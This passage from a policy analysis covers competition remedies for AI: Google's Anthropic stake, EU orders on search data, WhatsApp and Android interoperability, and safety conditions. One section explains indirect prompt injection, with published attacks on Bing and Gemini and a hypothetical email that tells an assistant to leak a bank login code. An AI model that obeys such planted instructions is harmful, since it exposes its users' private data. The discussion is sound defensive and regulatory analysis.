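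Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that the proposal had "blindsided" it. MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025) reported that it described Google as a minority investor with no votes, no board seat and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products. Anthropic argued that a rushed sale could depress its value and make it harder to raise money. MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* quotes its claim that larger competitors, including Google's Gemini, would gain an "unjustified windfall".

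The point about Gemini is good, because a remedy against Google should not strengthen Google. The point about price is an objection to a quick sale. A sale spread over several years would have done less damage, although Anthropic would still have lost a rich investor. The effect on safety would also have been mixed. Anthropic would have been free of an investor that competes with it, but it would have had less money for everything, including safety. Google would also have had more reason to race against Anthropic.

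The plaintiffs dropped the demand in March 2025. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cited new evidence of a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The plaintiffs still feared that Google would use its capital to influence AI companies, so they asked instead for 30 days' notice before Google bought any interest in a company with a generative AI product, or started or expanded a partnership with one. Google would have to give notice even of deals that the ordinary US filing rules did not cover.

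Anthropic also opposed the duty. Mehta refused to let it join the case as a party because neither company had said that Google wanted to invest more. He wrote that the harm Anthropic feared might "never come to pass", according to MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025). Anthropic and two technology industry groups then filed a brief arguing that the duty would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, Godoy reported for Reuters.

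The plaintiffs answered that requiring notice was not a ban. In the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), they also pointed out that Google's own expert had described the AI industry as well supplied with capital and cloud services. Their argument seems stronger, because investors already accept a similar wait for most large share purchases.

In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) rejected the notice duty the plaintiffs sought, but on a different ground. Google's violation had involved no acquisition or joint venture, and the court could not use the case to prevent unrelated future violations. Google therefore kept its stake in Anthropic and has to notify only the deals that the ordinary rules cover. PPC Land reported that Google appealed the final judgment in January 2026,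 but the company has no reason to challenge a point it won.

This ruling is a weaker precedent for merger reviews than it may seem. To defend the notice duty, the Department of Justice (2025) cited one that Bayer and Monsanto accepted for investments in seeds and digital farming. That duty was part of a settlement in a merger case, where the alleged harm was the acquisition itself. An authority reviewing a cloud provider's purchase of a stake could ask for notice of later purchases on the same basis.

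Notice would also have been more useful than Mehta expected. Officials would probably have learned about Google's later share option in Anthropic, and Google's right to tie funding to revenue targets, before those terms took effect. Notice gives an authority time to ask how a new investment might affect a lab's incentives, though it does not change those incentives itself.

### The deployment safety board

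Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership already included a deployment safety board, with members from both companies, that was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them.

In late 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology, but later acknowledged it. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval by chance, from an employee.

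The board could review a release, but the episode suggests that neither company could reliably detect a breach or had any penalty for one. An authority that relies on such a board should at least ask who checks that companies submit their models to it.

Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention the board when they announced their new terms in October 2025, and it is unclear what remains of it. OpenAI can now sell through other clouds, so a board shared only with Microsoft would no longer cover every route to the public. An authority could ask both companies whether the board still meets, which models it has reviewed since 2023 and whether it has ever refused one.

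Competition conditions could unintentionally abolish a joint safety board that gives one AI developer a say over another's launches and early access to its models. Conditions that limit vetoes and information sharing would prohibit both. An authority that wants to keep the safety review could let the developer launching a model consult the other's safety staff but make the final decision itself.

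### A worked example

Suppose a cloud provider that trains its own models buys 20 per cent of a lab's voting shares. In return, the lab agrees to run and sell its models only on the provider's cloud for ten years, and to give the provider early notice of its launches. The authority has jurisdiction and finds two harms. Rival clouds can't offer the lab's models, and the provider can influence and observe a competitor. It might draft two conditions:

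1. The lab may buy computing power from any supplier, and may offer its models on any cloud to any organisation, including one that only tests them. The provider will not make its prices, capacity or funding depend on that choice. If the provider ends or reduces its supply, it will continue to provide the contracted capacity at the contracted price for 24 months, unless the lab agrees to a shorter period. The lab may refuse any host that does not meet its written security standards.
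2. The provider will not try to advance, delay or prevent the release of the lab's models, or to change the tests that the lab runs first. It will keep the lab's unreleased models, training methods and launch plans away from anyone who works on its own models. Either company may warn named security staff at the other about an attack, serious misuse or a dangerous capability. Those staff may use the information only to reduce the danger.

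The first condition passes the test fairly easily because it reverses the exclusive deal. The words about testing let the lab admit evaluators but do not require it to, so it can still turn them away, though it can no longer say that its contract forbids them. The authority would need evidence for the 24-month figure, such as how long other labs have taken to switch cloud providers. In the Google case, the court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) repeated that no remedy can stand "absent a factual basis to support it".

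In the second condition, the ban on delaying or preventing a release is easy to defend, because a provider could use that power to protect its own models. The word "advance", which stops the provider from pushing for an earlier launch, may be the most valuable word in the draft for safety, but it is harder to defend because an earlier launch usually looks like more competition. The authority could argue that the lab must set its own dates if it is to compete independently, and that nobody could police a ban on one kind of pressure without the other. If that argument failed, the authority could delete the word and keep the rest of the condition.

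The provider could still get around the condition by setting a revenue target that the lab can meet only by launching on time. A US court might not accept a general clause against evasion, since Judge Mehta rejected several in the Google case as too vague. The draft condition should therefore explicitly prohibit revenue targets tied to unreleased models, if the authority has evidence that the provider would use them.

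Other safety terms are easier to classify if the authority asks what the deal changes.

| Proposed term | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab may let outsiders test its models on any cloud | Yes | Exclusive hosting would have prevented this |
| The provider may not interfere with testing before release | Probably | It protects the lab's independence from a competitor |
| The lab must keep publishing its test results | Only with evidence | Customers must value the results, and the deal must make the lab likely to stop |
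| The lab must give government testers 60 days with each model | No | The lab had no such duty before the deal |
| The lab must spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research | No | The deal did not create the shortage |
| The provider must approve each release on safety grounds | No | It gives a competitor a veto and makes the harm worse |

As the third term shows, the argument that safety is part of quality can justify preserving a safety practice that a deal threatens, but not creating a new one. The fourth and fifth terms may matter more for safety than anything in the two draft conditions, but they need a different legal basis.

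Regulators have already used charity law to secure safety conditions from an AI developer. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted safety terms. One term, which a competition authority could not have required, allows a committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent to halt the release of a model.

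### Promises outside a review

Companies sometimes make promises before any authority asks for them. When Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face, its co-founder Huang (2026) said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on it. More than 18 million people use the hub, which holds over 3 million models, so the promise matters to safety researchers as well as to Nvidia's competitors.

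A developer would probably find it difficult to enforce Nvidia's promise about computing power. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Nvidia put its other three promises in a securities filing, but not this one. Securities law mainly protects investors from misleading statements and gives a researcher or a rival chip maker no right to equal treatment. The announcement also sets no period for the promise and no procedure for complaints.

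If the Justice Department made the pledge a binding condition, it would have to add these details and an exception for dangerous models. A strict duty to host every developer's models could stop Hugging Face from removing one built to write malware. The condition should let Hugging Face remove dangerous models under published rules that apply equally to Nvidia's models.

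## Ordering a dominant firm to share data or distribution

Even a dominant firm can normally choose whom it deals with. Courts seldom interfere, because a firm that must share what it builds has less reason to build it, and a court that orders sharing has to set the price and terms. An official who wants to order a dominant firm to supply its AI rivals therefore needs either a recognised exception or a different legal basis.

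### When a firm must deal with its rivals

The main US exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up profitable business without a good reason.

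In *Trinko* (2004) the Court refused to extend this exception to Verizon, which had given rival phone companies poor access to its network. Verizon shared the network only because a telecommunications law required it to, and regulators already supervised that duty. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of liability.

EU law began from a similarly strict position. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the larger firm would have to agree only if the network was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller firm, and the refusal had no objective justification. The network was not indispensable, because newspapers could also reach readers by post and through shops.

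The Court relaxed this test in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that an app maker need not prove that a platform is indispensable if the owner built it for other companies to use as well. The owner can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it must make the app work with the platform within a reasonable time, and may charge a fair price.

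None of these cases concerned an AI model, and with eight developers at the frontier, it would be hard to show that any lab is dominant. A dominant lab that had always kept its weights private would have a strong defence under *Trinko* and *Bronner*. If it sold access through an API, it would have opened a platform to others, so *Android Auto* might apply. If it supplied a competitor and then cut it off for safety reasons, its conduct could look like that of the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*.

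### Three orders that affect AI

Three recent orders avoid the strictest of these tests.

The US judgment against Google requires sharing as a remedy for exclusive distribution contracts that protected its search monopoly, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove an unlawful refusal to deal. In the December 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta still quoted the warning in *Trinko* against any duty to deal that a court cannot "adequately and reasonably supervise".

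The European Commission made its decision of 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. Article 6(11) already required Google to share search data with rival search engines, so the Commission only had to specify how. It did not find a breach or impose a fine. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced both this decision and a companion decision telling Google to open Android features to rival assistants.

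The WhatsApp order of 9 June 2026 is an interim measure in an abuse-of-dominance case against Meta. The Commission needed to find only an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Meta had allowed rival AI assistants on WhatsApp and then excluded them, much as the ski company dropped the joint ticket. It had also built WhatsApp's business service for other companies to use, which makes the case resemble *Android Auto*.

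| | US search judgment | EU search-data decision | WhatsApp order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Search and AI competitors that the plaintiffs certify | Search engines, including chatbots that search the web | Providers of AI assistants that compete with Meta's |
| What they get | Information about Google's index, some user data, search results and text ads | Daily records of queries, rankings, views and clicks | Access to WhatsApp's business service |
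| Price | Marginal cost for the data | Cost plus a capped return | The earlier terms, with free service messages |
| Main safeguards | Security standards, audits, yearly recertification | Anonymisation, separate storage, audits | Those in the earlier terms |
| Duration | Six years | Up to five years for each recipient | Up to three years |

Google is fighting both search orders. Its appeal against the US judgment was still under way at the end of August. In late September it challenged the EU decision in court in Luxembourg and asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). There was no public sign of a ruling on the suspension by early December. Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing in January 2027.

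### Extending a search case to AI

The US case began as a dispute about search engines, but Mehta's remedies also cover generative AI. He found that chatbots that search the web do a similar job to search engines, and he did not want Google to extend its dominance from search to chatbots. AI developers can therefore qualify for the data and for syndication, which lets them send a user's query to Google and show the results.

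The judgment also limits Google's control over distribution. Google proposed terms that would have let it license Google Maps only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in AI and that Microsoft tied its own assistant to other products in the same way. Mehta found no evidence for the claim about Microsoft, and said the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them. He banned such conditions for AI products as well as for search, and limited the distribution contracts to one year.

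Mehta narrowed the plaintiffs' definition of the products covered, which would have included anything that uses generative AI, even features in Gmail and Photos. He limited it to products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. That clearly includes a general chatbot, but probably not a specialised coding tool. He also made the judgment binding on Google DeepMind where it helps to develop these products, although it is a separate subsidiary.

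### Sharing searches without identifying the searchers

A search record can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a job, so much of the EU decision concerns anonymisation. Google had offered rivals a dataset since March 2024, but it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That rule removed at least 90 per cent of unique queries. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

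The Commission's method tests the parts of a query instead of the whole. PPC Land describes four steps in its account of the full decision:

1. Google deletes account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and exact times, but keeps the date.
2. It splits each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words. It keeps the query only if more than 50 signed-in users searched for each part within a 13-month period. It also drops any query longer than 95 per cent of those in the same language.
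3. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If not, it gives only the country. If the group is still too small, it deletes the record.
4. It links no more than three consecutive queries from the same person.

The second step would therefore remove a search for a plumber's phone number unless more than 50 people had looked up that number. These rules remove 10 to 20 per cent of unique queries. Recipients must also sign contracts that forbid them to re-identify anyone, combine the data with other records or pass it on.

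Google's central objection is that it must share search history "without sufficient anonymization", as quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. Google's engineers tested the April draft and said they had identified several people within two hours. The Commission replied that the engineers had picked worst cases, worked without any of the required security controls, and had not shown that anyone could identify a chosen person or large numbers of people.

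Google did expose weaknesses in the April draft, which set the group size in the third step at 50. The Commission raised it to 1,000 after the consultation. Google also found that the Commission's test report understated the chance of correctly linking very similar queries in a group of 5,000, giving it as 20 per cent when it was about 50 per cent. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* welcomes the changes but notes that an unusual combination of common words can still get through and may identify one person.

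Google and the Commission also use "anonymous" differently. Google warns applicants on its programme page that they will receive personal data, which is true of people whose names appear in other people's searches. The Commission says the DMA requires Google to anonymise only the person who typed the query, and that ordinary data protection law covers everyone else. The term "search history" is misleading, because the records link at most three queries. Google's objections justified making the order stricter, which the Commission has done, but they do not justify Google's original dataset, which protected users mainly by leaving out most of what rivals needed.

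An official who consults on an order like this should ask respondents who pays them. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the April draft, and at least 30 of them made submissions or contacted the Commission. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

### Price and the incentive to delay

Google used to charge up to €9.9 million for three months of data. Under the decision, it can recover only the extra cost of sharing, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital. It may add a margin for very large recipients, such as those with a market value of at least €75 billion, so the largest AI labs could pay more than a small search engine.

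ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) that this way of pricing does too little to protect Google's incentive to invest. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the draft because sharing should help competitors overcome Google's advantage of scale. ITIF's concern is weaker because Google keeps its algorithms and recipients may not use the data to copy its results systematically.

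Cost-based pricing creates a different problem, because it gives Google an incentive to delay sharing or make the data less useful. Wolters Kluwer points out that a patent owner wants more licensees because they pay, whereas Google will earn almost nothing from sharing and will strengthen its competitors. The decision sets deadlines but gives recipients no temporary access while they argue with Google about price.

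### Meta's case for closing WhatsApp

After its October 2025 ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp, Meta offered to readmit them for a fee. The European Commission rejected that offer and ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms until the investigation ends. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that its rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

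Meta's last two arguments are hard to reconcile. By offering access for a fee, Meta implied that its systems could carry rival assistants if someone paid for the capacity. A high enough fee can also exclude rivals as effectively as a ban if Meta's own assistant doesn't pay it.

Meta has a better point about who bears the cost. In ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it complains that OpenAI and other very large companies will use for free a service that many European businesses pay for. The order restores free "service messages", WhatsApp's term for replies in a conversation that the user started. A chatbot may send far more of these than a shop does, and its developer has no reason to limit them when they are free.

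A cost-based price like the one in the search decision would address this complaint, but the Commission gave Google six months to calculate that price, and an interim order is supposed to work faster. The Commission could perhaps have set free access for a few months and a cost-based fee after that.

### Who gains from sharing

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, data sharing makes labs less careful, but a restriction in the EU decision should weaken this effect. Recipients may use the data to improve web search, including the search part of a chatbot, but not to train general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The order should therefore bring rivals closer to Google in finding and ranking web pages, but do much less to help them build more capable models.

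The limit on training will be hard to enforce. Recipients may train models that rank and retrieve pages, and the decision anticipates that some will also train chatbot models on the data. Only the underlying general model may not be trained on it. Auditors will have to check which model a developer trained on which records. Anyone drafting a similar order should keep this restriction and require recipients to log every model trained on the data, as the EU decision does.

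Even if every firm obeys the order, it will still add some pressure to race. A chatbot with better search attracts more customers, and their payments can fund the next model. Google may also release its own AI products sooner if it sees its lead in search shrinking. But a chatbot that retrieves better sources should make fewer false statements, which is a safety improvement that customers notice.

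The orders do not favour labs that spend heavily on safety. Google must offer the EU data to every eligible company on non-discriminatory terms, and the decision names ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe together as rivals whose search lags behind Google's. A safety-focused lab may gain more if it currently depends on a competitor for search results. That dependence can be risky. In August 2025, Microsoft closed its existing search APIs and offered a replacement that cost at least 40 per cent more.

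The EU decision is also unlikely to bring in many new competing labs. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of operation there or more than €50 million of capital. Wolters Kluwer criticises these thresholds for excluding technically excellent companies that lack money. The thresholds may modestly help safety by keeping out some new firms, since new garages were the most lenient in the study of New York emissions tests.

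The WhatsApp order gives rivals access to customers instead of data. It doesn't make their models more capable, but for a lab with no phone, browser or messaging service of its own, this access may be worth more than search records. It would benefit any lab that Meta had shut out, whether cautious or careless.

The orders probably help safety-minded rivals about as much as they speed up everyone else. They should have little effect on the race to build more capable models as long as the ban on training holds, but they could affect competition between consumer products much more. Nobody has measured either effect, and data sharing in the EU will not start until 2027 at the earliest.

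### Security tests, but no safety test

An access order needs rules on who qualifies, and a safety condition would fit naturally among them. The two search orders already contain many eligibility tests, while the WhatsApp order only restores the previous terms.

| Test for the recipient | Order | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Meets data security standards and accepts regular audits | US and EU | Searchers' privacy |
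| Poses no risk to US national security | US | The state |
| Has a credible plan to invest and compete in search | US and EU | The purpose of the order |
| Is not subject to EU sanctions | EU | EU foreign policy |
| Is not under the control of a country that poses a serious cyber or data protection risk | EU | Searchers and the state |
| Has enough users, and a record in the EU or substantial capital | EU | The purpose of the order |
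| Protects data to EU standards if it leaves Europe | EU | Searchers' privacy |
| Poses no threat to public security | EU | The public |

None of these tests covers the safety of the recipient's AI models. A lab could qualify without ever having checked whether its chatbot helps people make weapons. The closest requirement is to examine any model trained on the data before deploying it, but only to make sure it does not repeat records in a way that could identify a searcher. According to PPC Land, the recipient is responsible for this examination, while Wolters Kluwer says that Google submits the evaluation.

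The audits are just as narrow. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment with encryption, strong authentication and logs of every access. An independent auditor must approve these controls before the data arrives and at least once a year after that, but may not examine parts of the company that never touch the data. The audit will therefore cover how a lab protects Google's search records, but usually not its own model weights.

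Some of the tests may still affect safety indirectly. Under the EU decision, one sign of a risky country is a law requiring companies to report software flaws to the state before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has had such rules since 2021, so the decision may exclude some Chinese developers regardless of their models' safeguards.

### Adding a safety term

Whoever drafts a safety term must first decide who will apply it. In the EU, Google screens applicants for sanctions and foreign control. Wolters Kluwer considers this "wholly inappropriate", because such judgments normally belong to governments, which have better information. Letting Google judge the safety of its rivals' models would be worse, since it could find fault with every one. In the US, the plaintiffs decide, with advice from a technical committee. A public body or an independent assessor should apply any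 safety test.

The next problem is the legal basis. Article 6(11) mentions anonymisation as a limit on sharing and nothing about safe models. When Google asked for other restrictions on the data, the Commission answered that they had no basis in the text. Yet the Commission added its own tests of security and investment plans, which it could defend because they protect searchers or keep recipients to the purpose of the order. A safety term has the best chance if it also deals with harm that the shared data might cause. It could read:

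> Before a recipient deploys a model trained on the dataset, an independent assessor will test whether that training has made the model better at locating private individuals or at finding instructions for causing serious physical harm. The recipient will correct any such effect before deployment. The assessor will report to the Commission and will not disclose the results to Google.

The part about private individuals should be fairly easy to justify, as it extends the existing model test from people who search to people whom others search for. The part about physical harm needs evidence that better search data has this effect. The Commission could gather that evidence by testing a model before and after training it on a sample of the data. The term would not cover a lab's other models, however dangerous they were.

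The US requirement that a recipient pose no risk to national security is broader. The plaintiffs could ask whether a lab protects its weights from foreign spies, or whether its safeguards against weapons misuse work. They would need evidence that the answers affect the risk of sharing data with the lab, because Mehta insisted on a factual basis for each remedy. Such a vague requirement would also let a government withhold data from a lab it disliked for reasons unrelated to security, so the plaintiffs should publish their criteria before they judge any applicant.

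Mehta's yearly recertification could keep such a test up to date. Google asked for recertification because a company might qualify and then misuse the data or abandon its plan to compete. The plaintiffs called it red tape and preferred to audit companies that looked suspicious. Mehta sided with Google because an audit finds harm only after it has happened. That reasoning suits AI especially well, because a lab that was safe to supply one year may have a far more capable model the next.

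A distribution order needs a different term, one that lets Meta remove a harmful assistant from WhatsApp without breaching the order. WhatsApp's users include teenagers and people in distress, and an assistant that encouraged self-harm could reach them within hours. The Commission could allow removal on the terms suggested for Hugging Face, with published rules that also bind Meta's own assistant, and require Meta to send the Commission its reasons the same day.

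## Ordering interoperability on devices and in the cloud

An interoperability mandate can give a rival's assistant on a phone abilities that the operating system's maker normally reserves for its own assistant. Other apps usually run in a sandbox, which stops them from reading one another's files or pressing one another's buttons. If a user asks for a taxi in time for their flight, the assistant has to hear its wake word while the screen is off, find the flight in the email app, and order the car in the taxi app. A rival that lacks even one of these abilities can't finish the task, however good its model is.

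The usual obstacle to switching cloud providers is software that a lab has built around one provider's databases, login system and chips. A mandate can require the provider to export data in a common format and publish its interfaces, so that the lab has less to rewrite when it moves.

### What Google must open on Android

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026, a companion to the search-data decision, applies this duty to 11 features that matter for AI assistants. The Commission says that many of these features are available almost exclusively to Gemini, and that about 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have Android devices.

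| Purpose | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Starting | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Understanding | Central access to app data | Search data on the phone that apps and the user choose to share | Yes |
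| Understanding | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions before the user asks | Yes |
| Understanding | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting | Structured integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through functions that an app offers | Yes |
| Acting | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would, in a background window | Yes |
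| Acting | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Computing | Google's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Computing | Other on-device models | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Computing | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and can't insist that the user make the rival the default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, rivals must get it at the same time. The timetable runs for two years:

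- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms for certification and consult on them.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start taking applications. It then has four weeks to assess each one.
- By 1 August 2027, it must open the features, in the Android 18 release.
- By 1 August 2028, in Android 19, it must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The deadlines still apply unless the court suspends them.

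### A safety test for assistants

The user has to consent before an assistant gets any of the features, and EU law on data protection and product security still applies. For the five features marked "Yes" in the table, Google may also require an assistant to meet published standards of privacy, security and integrity, but it can't add commercial conditions.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), these standards may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and its developer to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and monitor how well the assistant resists them. Developers can apply to Google or to an outside certifier Google has approved. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

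Unlike the search and WhatsApp orders, the Android decision therefore allows a test of the AI product itself. Certification could be the kind of enforced minimum that keeps safety steady in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A developer that wants its assistant to operate other apps can't save time by leaving it easy to hijack. The test protects phone users, but it probably does little to stop a model from helping its own user harm someone else.

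The test's value will depend on Google's terms. Wolters Kluwer objects that the criteria are too vague to verify and that they let Google judge its competitors. Security specialists who respond to the consultation in early 2027 could ask for a published set of attacks that every assistant, including Gemini, must withstand. They could also ask for a new assessment whenever a developer replaces the underlying model, because a certificate for the old model is weak evidence that the new one is secure.

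### How attackers hijack an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this without access to the victim's device by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot try to extract personal details from its user.

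The amount of damage depends on the agent's permissions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns of "excessive agency", or giving an agent more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in 2025 against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An assistant with the Android features would have all three. A malicious email could contain instructions for it to find a bank's login code in the user's messages and send it to a stranger.

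Training a model to ignore such instructions helps only partly. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at frontier labs, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Limits on the agent's actions are more dependable. A phone could require the user to confirm every payment, or block an assistant from sending messages when it has just read a stranger's email.

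Google's own assistant, Gemini, has had the same weakness. In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in calendar invitations, and Gemini followed them, operating the lights and boiler in a smart home and starting a video call on the victim's phone. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

The Android decision therefore extends an existing risk to more developers. People will find serious flaws more often in ten popular assistants than in one, but each flaw will expose fewer users. If every rival were as secure as Gemini, the expected number of victims would be roughly the same. The added danger comes from less secure rivals, which is why the certification terms matter.

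### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google said in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps would get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers do now. In August, two of its security executives made three specific complaints in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026).

Their best argument concerns ambient data. Google must offer the live microphone, camera and screen feed to any app, without requiring certification, and they say malware authors want this "continuous, hidden background access". The Commission answers that rivals will get the feed under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google's own services, so the access should not be hidden. But consent is a weak defence against prompt injection. A user who trusts an assistant will let it watch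 the screen, and can't know that a web page will later take control of the assistant. An assistant that can see the screen and use the internet can leak what it sees without using any of the five restricted features.

They also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and grant even screen automation to an uncertified app. This risk is real, because scammers often talk people into changing their phone's settings. A one-day delay before the bypass took effect would probably defeat many scams, since they depend on urgency, and would inconvenience a determined user very little.

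The complaint about outside certifiers is less convincing. Kleidermacher and Liderman say these bodies would admit apps "without any oversight by Google", but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke a certificate. Outside certifiers are a useful check on Google, which would otherwise decide alone which of its competitors were safe. But they might compete by being lenient, as the New York garages did, so Google's power to remove a certifier has some value too.

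Twelve outside experts signed the Google post. Several work for companies that test or certify products and may get work from the scheme, so their support is not fully independent. Apple (2026) told the Commission that the draft measures created a risk of voice activation recording people by accident, but Apple is also an interested party because its iPhone software is subject to the same article.

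Apple and the Commission failed to agree on how Apple could introduce its Siri AI feature in the EU. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple wanted rival assistants to reach its devices' functions through a "Trusted System Agent", and said regulators would accept none of its proposals. The Commission said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and had asked for a blanket exemption. Dirk Auer, a critic of the Android mandate, argues in ICLE's *EU’s Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants. A Bruegel working paper, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), considered the April draft well targeted because it covered the access points that an assistant needs to function properly.

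EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed a compromise in which access at the level of ordinary apps would be open, and deep access would be limited to products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product security law. The final decision moved towards this idea by adding certification for five features. Adding ambient data to the list would address Google's strongest objection with little harm to competition, as long as someone other than Google could grant the certificate.

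### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services to come under the DMA. They have until early June 2027 to comply.

Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met the thresholds that normally lead to designation, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Cloud providers sell mostly to businesses, so the individuals who use their services are hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission can still designate a service after a market investigation. It opened one for each company on 18 November 2025 and worked in a joint team with the Dutch competition authority (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*).

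In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission justifies the designation by noting that AWS and Azure are the EU's largest cloud providers and have led the market for nearly two decades. Many businesses depend on them to reach consumers, and proprietary technical features make it hard to switch providers. Large investments in AI services reinforce that dependence.

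The preliminary findings in June had gone further on AI. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The companies' ties to frontier labs were therefore part of the preliminary case for designation, even though the Commission had no power to review most of those ties as mergers.

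Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that Amazon said it would challenge the designation in court and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. Google has about 14 per cent of the world market, against 28 per cent for AWS and 21 per cent for Azure, so the Commission had a reason to start with the larger two. But these designations will not help a lab that wants to leave Google's cloud.

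### Duties that suit the cloud and duties that don't

Kirkwood identifies two duties that could apply directly. Article 6(6) bars gatekeepers from restricting switching between software services accessed through their platforms. A company on AWS might rely on it to replace Amazon's model-hosting service with another. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time data portability, which would help customers move to another cloud.

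Both articles protect "end users", and a frontier lab may not be one. The DMA calls a company a business user if it uses a platform to serve its own customers, as a lab does when it runs its API on AWS. For that work, these other duties are likely to matter more:

- Article 6(10) gives business users free, real-time access to the data that they and their customers generate on the platform.
- Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using a business user's non-public data to compete with it. A provider that trains its own models could not use what it learns from hosting a lab, which gives the lab some of the protection of an information firewall.
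- Article 6(13) bans disproportionate general conditions for ending the service.

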